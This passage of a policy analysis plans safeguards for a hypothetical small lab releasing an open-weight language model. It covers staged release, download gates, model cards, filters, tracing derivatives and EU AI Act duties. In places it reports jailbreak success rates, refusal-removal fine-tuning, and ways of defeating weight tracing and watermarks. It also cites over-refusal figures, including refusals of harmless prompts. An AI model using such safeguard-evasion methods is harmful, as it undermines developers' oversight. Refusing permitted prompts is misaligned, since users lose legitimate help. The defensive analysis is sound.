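The plan that Thinking Machines set out in July 2026 starts with a hosted service for a limited group, widens to a monitored public service and may eventually reach open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as an extra step before that. (The company runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that step.) It gives each kind of early access a purpose:

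- Defenders use the hosted model to find weaknesses and patch their systems before attackers have it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which a small group of trusted organisations received first.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model into protective tools, such as programs that find and repair software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers study the weights directly, to learn how the safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst.
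- The public uses the model under monitoring, which shows patterns of misuse before the controls come off.

Thinking Machines makes each of these steps depend on evidence, so the sequence is not fixed and may not end in open weights. The company has not specified what evidence should justify the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in ability or ease of access should pause the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework with criteria for access and for stopping.

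These questions are hard, but a lab that hasn't answered them can call almost any schedule a staged release. GPT-2's release partly answers the question about evidence, because OpenAI could compare the newest version with one that was already public and see how little it added. A small lab can make the same comparison with its reference model. It could decide before the trial that it will pause if any tester gets dangerous help from its model that the same tester can't get from the reference model. A lab of twenty people can't measure society's readiness, however.

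### How much of a head start defenders get

Early access for defenders helps only if they finish their work in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race in which defenders must deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, and the early-access window lasts *τ* years. If both times are random with constant rates, then:

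chance of a useful head start = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In Commey's baseline, *λ* is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need three months on average (*μ* = 4), a 90-day window gives them a 57% chance of a useful head start and a two-week window gives them 14%. Under these rates, which are assumed rather than measured, a very short window is of little use to defenders even when the model is new to attackers.

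Attackers can already download a stronger model than a mid-capability one, so a staged release cannot create an exclusive head start, however long it lasts. Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays only people who can't get the same ability elsewhere. For a mid-capability model, those are mostly people who want that particular model because it is small, cheap or good at their language. This group may include some casual misusers, but it also includes most of the legitimate users.

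The invented lab therefore has to justify a trial by what it would learn.

### What a hosted trial would cost

Renting eight H100s to offer the model to the public for 90 days would take 17,280 GPU-hours, or $43,200 at $2.50 an hour. That would use up the roughly $43,000 left in the lab's budget, before counting staff time. Keeping the service running, answering users and checking suspicious conversations could easily occupy one of the lab's twenty staff for the full three months.

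Eight chips are also far more than a small lab needs. At 10% of its rated speed, one H100 can process about 1,650 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter model, or 143 million a day. If each user uses 20,000 tokens a day, one chip could serve about 7,000 people and eight could serve about 57,000. Demand comes in peaks, so the real numbers would be lower, but two chips, which would cost $10,800, should be plenty for a lab few people have heard of.

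The harder problem is getting enough users to detect misuse. If one user in 1,000 tries something seriously harmful, the lab needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attempt. With 500 users, the chance is 39%, and lower still if the monitoring misses some attempts. The lab may not attract even 500 users, because well-known companies offer better models for free.

People planning misuse are the ones the lab most wants to observe, but they have good reason to avoid the trial because they can use a stronger open-weight model now, or wait 90 days and run this one unobserved. Finding no misuse during the trial would therefore provide almost no evidence about misuse after release. The trial could still reveal ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice or a tendency to agree with everything, but it might miss those too. OpenAI's small user trial missed GPT-4o's sycophancy,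 although some expert testers noticed that something was off.

That episode and the GPT-2 release both suggest that a few careful testers are more useful than many casual users. The lab could pay 20 outside testers for ten hours each and host the model for two weeks.

| Option | What the lab pays for | Cost before staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day public trial, eight chips | 17,280 H100-hours | $43,200 |
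| 90-day public trial, two chips | 4,320 H100-hours | $10,800 |
| 30 days with a third-party host | 720 H100-hours on one reserved chip | $1,800, plus the host's margin |
| Two-week preview, two chips | 672 H100-hours, and 200 hours of testing at $30 | $7,680 |

A third-party host is cheap and saves the lab most of the engineering. Some of the host's customers may also try the model, which would help with the shortage of users. But the host has to hold the weights before release, so the lab needs a contract that covers security and deletion. The lab also needs permission to see enough of the conversations to learn from them. A host that promises its customers privacy may refuse, and the lab would then be paying mainly for publicity.

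In a paid preview, the lab chooses its own testers, who may fear losing access if they report something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. A small lab could ask a university group or a safety organisation to pick half of the testers, and pay everyone in advance so that their pay doesn't depend on what they find. Testers should include people who speak the model's main languages and people who would use it at work, since the earlier tests used mostly prepared prompts.

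### Download gates and licences

A gate requires people to complete a step before they can download the weights. On Hugging Face, that step is often just agreeing to share a username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), though some developers ask for more. Anyone can create a new email address in a minute, so this kind of gate doesn't identify people who want to stay anonymous.

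*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a gate that records each person's acceptance of the acceptable-use policy for Apertus, a family of open models. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute them, so someone who accepts the policy can legally post a copy without the gate. People who download that copy may never see the policy.

Access gates inconvenience legitimate users. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted user discussions on Hugging Face by topic and counted 85 about permission to access a model, mostly requests for access. It counted 61 about calling a model from code and only five about licensing terms.

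An automatic gate costs the lab nothing, and its one lasting benefit is a list of addresses to which the lab can send a warning if it finds a serious fault. Checking 1,000 applications by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours, or $7,500 at $30 an hour, and one dishonest recipient could still leak the weights, as somebody did with LLaMA.

A licence with use restrictions deters only people who care whether they break it. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the alleged military use of Meta's models that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. Restrictions influence companies and hospitals with lawyers, but these are seldom the main worry. They might prevent some careless uses, such as letting an untested model make medical decisions.

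The terms also need to be consistent. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 medical models and found that only 15 combined a standard open-source licence with ungated access. Prov-GigaPath has a permissive licence, but its access form limits it to research. HuatuoGPT-o1 also has a permissive licence, but a separate ethical statement restricts clinical and commercial use. A hospital can't easily tell which document to follow. The invented lab would do better to use a standard licence, which is free, and describe unsuitable uses plainly in the model's documentation.

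### Split hosting, hardware locks and encrypted models

Some technical schemes let people run part of a model, or a protected copy of it, while the developer keeps some control. Casper and colleagues discuss three such schemes as possible steps toward open weights. None of them counts as an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole model independently.

With split hosting, users download most of the model's layers and the lab keeps the rest on its server. Every token the model generates has to pass through both parts, so if a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer. Split hosting also may not keep the model secure. Attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions of small models, and nobody knows how much harder reconstruction gets with larger models or more withheld layers. Users also can't run the model when the lab's server is down,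 which defeats much of the purpose of running it locally.

A hardware lock ties the model to particular secure chips, so a copied file won't run elsewhere. Casper and colleagues think the specialised hardware could be prohibitive for developers with few resources. The lock would also exclude most of the people a small lab hopes to reach, who want to run the model on their own graphics cards.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The lab could publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt inputs, so every request would still have to go through the lab. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters in practice. The invented lab's model is at least 300 times larger, so the lab can't currently use this method, whatever its budget.

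### When staging is worth it

A long staged release is a poor use of money for a general-purpose text model that clearly trails the reference model in every dangerous domain. It gives defenders no head start, and the lab is unlikely to see much misuse. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier, partly to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. DeepSeek's policy calls for considering a phased release only at L2 and above.

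The case for staging is much stronger when the lab can't tell how its model compares with existing ones, either because the scores are too close to the reference model's to separate or because there is no good reference model. A specialised hacking model is the clearest case, because the lab can name the defenders who would benefit and attackers may have no equivalent. Ninety days of restricted access could then be worth more than anything else in the safety budget. A lab that already sells a hosted service should also release the model there first, since it is already paying for the chips and has customers who will report problems.

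The invented lab falls into none of these groups if its tests go as expected. It should still buy the two-week preview, because a fault found before release may take only a few hours of fine-tuning to fix. The preview leaves the lab with about $35,000, so if the testers find something the reference model can't match, the lab can afford a longer trial before releasing the weights.

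## Model cards, bundled filters and duties after release

After the invented lab publishes its weights, it can still tell people what it knows about the model, give them tools to run alongside it, and respond when something goes wrong. These practices mostly take staff time.

### What a model card is for

A model card is a published document that describes a model's training, tests, limits and intended uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 while at Google, and Hugging Face adopted it after they moved there. A card on the site is now a text file stored beside the weights, with machine-readable data at the top. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers mostly use cards to describe performance,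 and that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content".

A hospital can't act on that warning because it applies to every language model. A useful entry is specific enough that someone could repeat the test and find the lab was wrong. The table compares empty and useful entries for the invented lab's card, with made-up results.

| Topic | Empty entry | Useful entry |
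|---|---|---|
| Refusals | "We tested the model extensively for safety." | 3,000 harmful prompts in four domains, all in English, three answers each. 41 prompts (1.4%) produced at least one harmful answer. People checked 1,000 of the marking program's verdicts. |
| Hacking | "The model is not intended for offensive use." | 40 tasks, five attempts each, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Our model solved 9 and the strongest open-weight model solved 24. Our score was still rising at the limit, so treat it as a minimum. |
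| Safeguards removed | "The model has robust safeguards." | We spent $500 and two weeks of one person's time on a copy that doesn't refuse. It refused none of 300 test prompts. It scored 52% on our biology questions, and the reference model scored 71%. |
| Training data | "We filtered out harmful content." | A word list and a classifier removed 1.1% of documents. They covered biology only, and the word list is in English. We removed nothing about hacking. |
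| Known failures | "Outputs may be inaccurate." | The model refuses 5% of harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on customer service chats, it answers 6% of harmful ones. We did not test persuasion, help to novices or attacks on whole networks. |
| Contact | "Open an issue." | A private address that a named employee reads every working day, with a reply within five days. |

Most of the useful entries in a model card describe work the lab has already paid for, so the main added cost is the staff time to write them up. This should take up to eight working days if the testers keep proper records, and much longer if they have to reconstruct their settings afterwards.

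The lab doesn't have to design its own form. Chae and colleagues publish a template, and the UK AI Security Institute offers an example checklist of questions about how a developer managed the risks of an open-weight release. The template also covers which other models influenced the one being released. If the lab used another company's model to draft its refusal examples, its own model may have picked up that model's tendencies and weaknesses, and nobody downstream can know this unless the lab discloses it.

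### What developers publish

Most model cards on Hugging Face are too short to include much of this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found about 1.25 million cards, covering 67% of the models on the site, with a median length of 238 words.

Safety information is much rarer than model cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models and found a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them and technical limitations for 16.7%. Those shares may be too low, because the study's automated search presumably missed information that wasn't in the expected place. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although many cards have one.

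More popular models look better documented. Of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 498 had a card, 376 had safety-related content and 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The safety figure is probably too high, because they searched for keywords, and their list for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons includes any word that begins with "capabilit". A card that mentions coding capabilities would count as discussing weapons, which may help explain why 256 of the 500 were counted that way. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the level of detail in 100 cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while safety evaluations came up often but seldom in any depth.

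It is unclear whether users reward good documentation. Among their 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no relationship between downloads and the amount of safety-related vocabulary. An earlier study, described in *Learning From the Best* (2026), found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. The two results are compatible, since all 500 models are popular and the bottom 1,000 probably include many abandoned experiments. Together, they give a small lab little reason to expect that a careful card will attract many users.

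Large companies don't set a high standard either. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the fall doesn't all reflect greater secrecy, because the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) splits the developers of open models into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, with IBM's 95 the highest score in the index's history, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

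Companies tended to publish plenty of test results, but often without enough detail to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each one cares about transparency. That is encouraging for a small lab, which can make transparency a priority without buying more compute.

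The gaps are widest for the practices that matter most with open weights. Casper and colleagues searched ten model families' documentation for tampering evaluations. For six families, the documentation mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. It never mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or any method for tracing copies.

### Olmo and Apertus

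Two developers that publish their data as well as their weights do better. Ettinger and colleagues list the safety benchmarks they used for Olmo 3 and show its scores after each stage of training, beside those of named competitors. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's HarmBench score, for instance, rose from 67.8 after its first round of fine-tuning to 75.4 in the final version, compared with 81.9 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

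Ettinger and colleagues also combine ten safety measures into a single average, which is less helpful. If a model's refusal rate on one measure fell from 90% to 50%, the average would fall by only four points. Another problem is that one of the ten is the error rate on the WMDP questions about dangerous knowledge, so a model can look safer because it knows less or because it refuses more, and these two kinds of safety differ greatly in durability. A small lab should publish the separate scores, as Ettinger and colleagues also do.

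A public consortium led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. It has far more contributors than the invented lab, but its documentation shows how much a developer can improve in a year. *Apertus* (2025) warned in its safety statement that the models might hallucinate, "generate toxic outputs, and manifest other unsafe behaviors". This warning belongs in the table's middle column.

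*Apertus 1.5*, from October 2026, reports unfavorable results for the model. The 8-billion-parameter version complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests but with 31.5% of those using human-written jailbreaks. After the final training stages, it refused 81.5% of difficult but supposedly harmless prompts, up from 3.6%, though the team notes that refusing some of them is reasonable. It also failed to correct harmful health advice in Serbian, the least common of the five languages in the manual tests.

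Like OpenAI and Thinking Machines, the Apertus team tested copies of its model with the refusals removed. It gave these copies to outside evaluators, including a Swiss government laboratory for weapons risks and a commercial security firm for hacking. A bad result in the manual review could block the release. The team published verdicts rather than scores for these copies and withheld the test criteria because they could help attackers, so readers largely have to trust the verdicts. It did disclose that the weapons test was based on a scenario of someone working at home and excluded biological weapons, so anyone who disagrees with that exclusion knows which test to add.

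### Filters shipped beside the model

Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released filters alongside their open-weight models to check requests and answers. A small lab doesn't need to train its own, because it can point users to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence on 29 October 2025.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that check whether a text breaks a written policy the user supplies. A company can therefore change its rules by editing a document instead of training a new classifier. The smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which spare a small company some of the hardest drafting.

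The filter makes many mistakes. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on an internal OpenAI test covering several policies, the larger version was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. The filter's accuracy on any one policy is probably higher. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that using the filter to check every message may be too slow or expensive.

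The invented lab can measure the filter's value with little extra work by running it on the answers it collected in its refusal tests. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 1.4% of harmful prompts and the filter catches 80% of those answers. A company that uses the model with the filter would let through harmful answers to about 0.3% of harmful prompts. Someone who leaves the filter out would get harmful answers to 1.4%, or close to 100% if they also remove the refusals. The filter is worth about five days of work because it helps honest companies, but the lab shouldn't count it when estimating the risk of deliberate misuse.

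### Reports, corrections and withdrawal

A lab that can't see how people use its model depends on them to report faults. Users of the first Apertus models complained that long conversations broke down into repetition, especially when they switched languages. The team's benchmarks had not measured this, so the team added an automatic repetition check to its tests for the next version. The complaints improved a later model, though nobody could repair the copies already in circulation.

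Public incident reporting is still patchy. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, but this total depends on what people notice and choose to report. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models and found uneven progress. It assessed four practices, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

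When someone reports a fault, the lab should first try to reproduce it on its official file, because the cause may be somebody else's fine-tuning or a badly configured server. To do this, it needs to ask for the exact version, settings and prompt. Half a day a week seems reasonable for handling reports on a model with modest use, though one alarming news story could occupy a whole team for a fortnight.

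If the fault is in the official weights, the lab can publish a corrected version. The extra training might cost $500 and the repeated tests $3,500, and the work might take about ten days of staff time. Getting people to switch is harder. The Apertus team sends updates through its download gate, but they can't reach anyone who got the file elsewhere.

If the model has a serious fault, the lab can also withdraw the official weights, which slows the model's spread but doesn't stop it. The lab should leave the model card online with a warning at the top, because the card is the best source of information for people who already have the model.

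Signing the files takes about a day with free tools and makes corrections more trustworthy. The lab runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. It then signs the code with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file came from the lab and that nobody has altered it since. This protects users who check the signature from sabotaged copies posted under the lab's name, but it has no effect on people who want an altered copy.

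### Tracing and removing derivatives

Sooner or later, somebody will publish a harmful version of the model, and the lab may want the hosting site to take it down but will usually have no legal right to insist. Chae and colleagues explain that the Apache 2.0 licence grants rights too broad to allow limits on use, so the lab has to rely on the host's own rules. This is a small drawback of the standard licence, since a lab of twenty could hardly enforce use restrictions anyway.

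The lab should save its takedown requests for clear cases, such as a version advertised for making child sexual abuse material. A version that merely lacks refusals also has legitimate uses, including safety testing. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find the models that break their rules, so a specific, well-documented complaint probably helps.

Many uploaders name the model they started from. When they don't, the lab can compare the upload's weights with its own. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights are almost unrelated. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain strongly correlated with the original's. Researchers have built statistical tests for this correlation, and Casper and colleagues say that comparing two specific models takes little compute. The lab needs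 only one comparison for each suspected derivative, whereas mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions.

These tests work poorly on models merged from several parents, and most can't detect that a model with a different architecture was trained on the original's answers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also disguise its weights, for instance by reordering its internal units, which defeats a simple comparison without changing the model's behaviour.

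Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when derivatives are rare. Suppose a site receives 10,000 uploads, 50 of which derive from the lab's model. A test that catches 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other uploads will flag 45 real derivatives and about 100 unrelated models, so a person has to check each match before the lab accuses anyone.

A watermark is a mark that the lab adds deliberately. Some methods mark the text as the model generates it, but users can switch off the software that does this. Marks in the weights are harder to remove. One kind teaches the model an odd response to a secret prompt. Another adds a faint pattern to the weights. If *s* is a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each of *n* weights, the lab adds *ε* × *s* to the weights and later measures how well a suspect's weights match *s*:

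strength of the signal = *ε* × √*n* ÷ *σ*

Here *σ* is the typical size of a weight, and the result is in standard deviations above chance. With a billion weights and an *ε* of one thousandth of *σ*, the result is about 32, an unmistakable signal. Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects the signal, because its changes to the weights are unrelated to the secret pattern. Training a new model on the old one's answers removes it completely, because the new model has different weights.

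Casper and colleagues report a similar pattern. Some weight watermarks resist removal well but fail against distillation or a combination of attacks. Common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can also make current watermarks in generated content undetectable. The UK AI Security Institute compares model-tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to adopt the tracing methods.

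The invented lab can skip the watermark for its public release, because every copy would carry the same mark and the lab can already compare a suspected copy with the original weights. A watermark makes more sense when a lab gives weights to a few vetted researchers, because a different mark in each copy would let the lab tell whose copy leaked.

### How long documentation lasts

A published model card stays accurate about the lab's own release whatever others do to their copies. In that narrow sense, documentation is more durable than any safeguard in the weights, which fine-tuning can remove.

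People who use a derivative may never see the original model card, because the derivative gets its own page and a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card at all. If the uploader copies the original card, some of it may be false for the derivative. The record of what the lab filtered out of its training data remains true, but an afternoon of fine-tuning may change a refusal rate of 98.6%. The lab should therefore separate the training record from the test results and state that the results apply only to the exact file it signed.

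Developers who fine-tune a model can sometimes legitimately reuse the original model's safety test results. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and applied the results of its earlier worst-case tests to the new models because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives that reason and reports new tests of how the models behave in chat. A company that fine-tunes the invented lab's model could do the same if the original model card is detailed enough.

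Model cards help companies that want to avoid accidents, researchers who look for flaws, and other labs that need a baseline. They do not stop a determined misuser, who can ignore the warnings or even use the test scores to choose a model. Nobody has shown that better cards reduce harm, and Chae and colleagues list measuring that effect as an open problem. They also acknowledge the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They reply that readers of model cards are more technical, which is a fair point about the companies that build on a model but less so about their customers.

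### What the invented lab should do

The table lists the estimated working days needed before release and during the first year after it. Only cash spending comes out of the safety budget.

| Item | Days before release | Days in the first year | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | 8 | 2 | None |
| Bundled filter, with a policy and test results | 5 | 1 | $200 |
| Signed files | 1 | None | None |
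| Contact address and handling of reports | 1 | 26 | None |
| One corrected version | None | 10 | $4,000 |
| Withdrawal plan | 1 | 1 | None |
| Monthly search for harmful derivatives, and requests to hosts | 1 | 12 | $500 |
| Total | 17 | 52 | $4,700 |

The 69 days are about a third of one employee's working year. If the lab can't spare that much time, it should drop the monthly search first, since a new copy can appear the day after a host removes the old one. It should cut the model card and the contact address last. The cash costs leave about $30,000 of the safety budget unspent, and it would be sensible to keep that money until the first serious report arrives.

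## What current law asks of small open-weight developers

Almost all the safety work the hypothetical lab has paid for so far is voluntary. Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The lab's model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which exceeds only the lowest of the main thresholds.

| Legal category | Operations | Cost of that much chip time | The invented lab's model |
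|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (EU) | 10²³ | $175,000 | 11 times the level |
| Presumed systemic risk (EU) | 10²⁵ | $17.5 million | About a ninth of the level |
| Frontier model (California and New York) | 10²⁶ | $175 million | About 1% of the level |

The costs assume the same chip speed and hourly price as the lab's own training bill.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's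 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In one example in its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) concludes that a model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10²⁴ operations is probably general-purpose. That example closely resembles the invented lab's model. By the rule of six, the larger Olmo 3 model also qualifies. Puro-2B almost certainly doesn't, because its whole budget was about 3% of what 10²³ operations would cost the invented lab.

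The Commission changed its proposed level after a public consultation. Several of its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and it decided these were not typical of the developers it wanted to cover. The level is only a guide. A model that does nothing but transcribe speech or play chess isn't general-purpose, however much compute it used, and an unusually versatile model below the level may be general-purpose.

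The duties fall on whoever places the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even if they give it away. Uploading the weights to a public download site counts as placing the model on the market, wherever the lab is based, and the lab is the provider, not the hosting site. Low revenue therefore doesn't exempt a lab. A university or charity has a better argument that its release isn't commercial, but the Commission decides this case by case.

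A public hosted trial would trigger the duties before the weights were released, because offering a model through an online service also places it on the market. The hypothetical lab's two-week preview for 20 paid testers probably wouldn't trigger them, since the Act doesn't cover models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, although they can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can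 also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a mid-capability model should fall well short of that.

Compute is a rough guide to which open-weight models deserve this attention. By the rule of six, Thinking Machines' Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the level. At the chip speed assumed for the invented lab, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴, well under it, yet OpenAI thought that model worth an expensive worst-case study. (The Act counts all the compute that goes into a model, so OpenAI's own total may be higher.)

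### The open-source exemption

The EU AI Act places four main duties on providers of general-purpose models, according to the text as of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of this, unless the model has systemic risk.

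| Duty | Does it apply to an open-source release below the systemic-risk level? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how the provider tested the model and what it found | No |
| Give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
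| Publish a summary of the training content, on an official template | Yes |
| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | Yes |

EU law lets rights holders reserve their work from text and data mining, and a lab's copyright policy must provide for finding and respecting those reservations. The lab has to do this while it collects its training text. If it learns after pretraining that it ignored some reservations, the only complete fix is to train again, which would cost $1.9 million.

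The exemption removes the two duties that deal with test results and limitations, because the Commission counts a model as transparent if its weights, architecture and information on its use are public. That reasoning is unconvincing for safety, since nobody can tell a model's refusal rate or biology score by looking at its weights, and many open-weight developers publish very little about either. The Commission kept the copyright and training-data duties because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them, but these two have the least to do with dangerous capabilities.

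To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The standard Apache 2.0 licence should pass. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to ask for separate permission. The guidelines allow some specific limits on use for safety reasons, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions.

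The lab could accidentally lose the exemption by putting a gate on downloads. The Commission accepts checks on users' identities if they are reasonable safety measures and don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But charging for commercial use counts as making money from the model, and so does collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is used only for security (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The invented lab can probably keep a list of email addresses to warn users about faults, but not to send them a marketing newsletter.

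A lab could also try to avoid the EU by first supplying its model elsewhere and clearly ruling out use in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a European product becomes the provider instead of the lab. That company would have to summarise training data it may never have seen, so few companies would want the model.

### Labs that modify someone else's model

A lab that fine-tunes a published model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the invented lab's model, that threshold is 3.6 × 10²³ operations, which would mean training it on another 2 trillion tokens at a cost of about $630,000 in chip time.

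If the fine-tuning lab doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which costs about $58,000. That is enough compute to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 185 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning projects use. The European Commission accepts that few modifications reach these thresholds today and says the rule is mainly meant for larger ones in the future. If a lab does exceed the threshold, its obligations cover only its own changes and the data it added.

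The rule depends much more on the amount of training than on its subject. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to their filtered models, they used 305 million tokens, less than a six-thousandth of the 2 trillion in the example above. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant if it greatly changed what a model can do. In practice, though, a lab that tunes a model on virology papers can expect to fall outside these duties.

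The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. If the invented lab publishes a corrected version, that version doesn't legally count as a new model, but the lab may have to update its training summary.

### Fines and other powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

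For a small lab, the fixed sum of €15 million is always higher than 3% of turnover. If the invented lab turned over €2 million a year, 3% would be €60,000, but its maximum fine would still be €15 million, several times what it spent on training. The Act gives small firms the lower of the two limits for some fines, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that this relief covers only fines under Article 99, while fines on model providers come under Article 101. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate, so a €15 million fine for a late training summary is very unlikely, though a lab's investors may ask about it.

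The Commission can also demand information and access to the model for its own evaluation. The provider's answers must not be incorrect, incomplete or misleading, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. For an open-weight model, such a request can affect only the official files, not copies that people have already downloaded.

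A small lab may be most likely to come to the European Commission's attention through a complaint. On 31 July 2026 the Commission opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose AI models to report providers for breaking the rules (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)). For example, a company can use it to report a lab whose training summary it can't find.

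### The 2026 amendments and abuse imagery

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change Article 53, so the invented lab's copyright and training-data duties remain the same. Most of its relief for small firms concerns high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Makers of these systems get simpler paperwork and more time to comply, until December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system.

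The amendment that matters most to open-weight developers is a new ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It has no compute level and no exception for small firms. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
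- The system foreseeably and repeatably produces it, without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list data cleaning, refusal training and output filters among the possible steps. They also say that what a provider can reasonably do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

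For an image generator with open weights, much depends on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Leaving out a filter that came as a separate file is surely not significant, so a lab would be unwise to rely on one. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. It changes the weights, which sounds significant, but it can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If courts decide that fine-tuning of this kind isn't significant, very few open image generators will be safe from the ban. Removing sexual images and images of children from the training data looks like the safest course, because the protection doesn't depend on users leaving a safeguard in place.

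It is also unclear whether a bare weights file is an "AI system", since the Act distinguishes systems from the models inside them. But its mention of open-source releases suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to exclude them. The invented lab's model is unaffected because it produces only text.

### California, New York and Illinois

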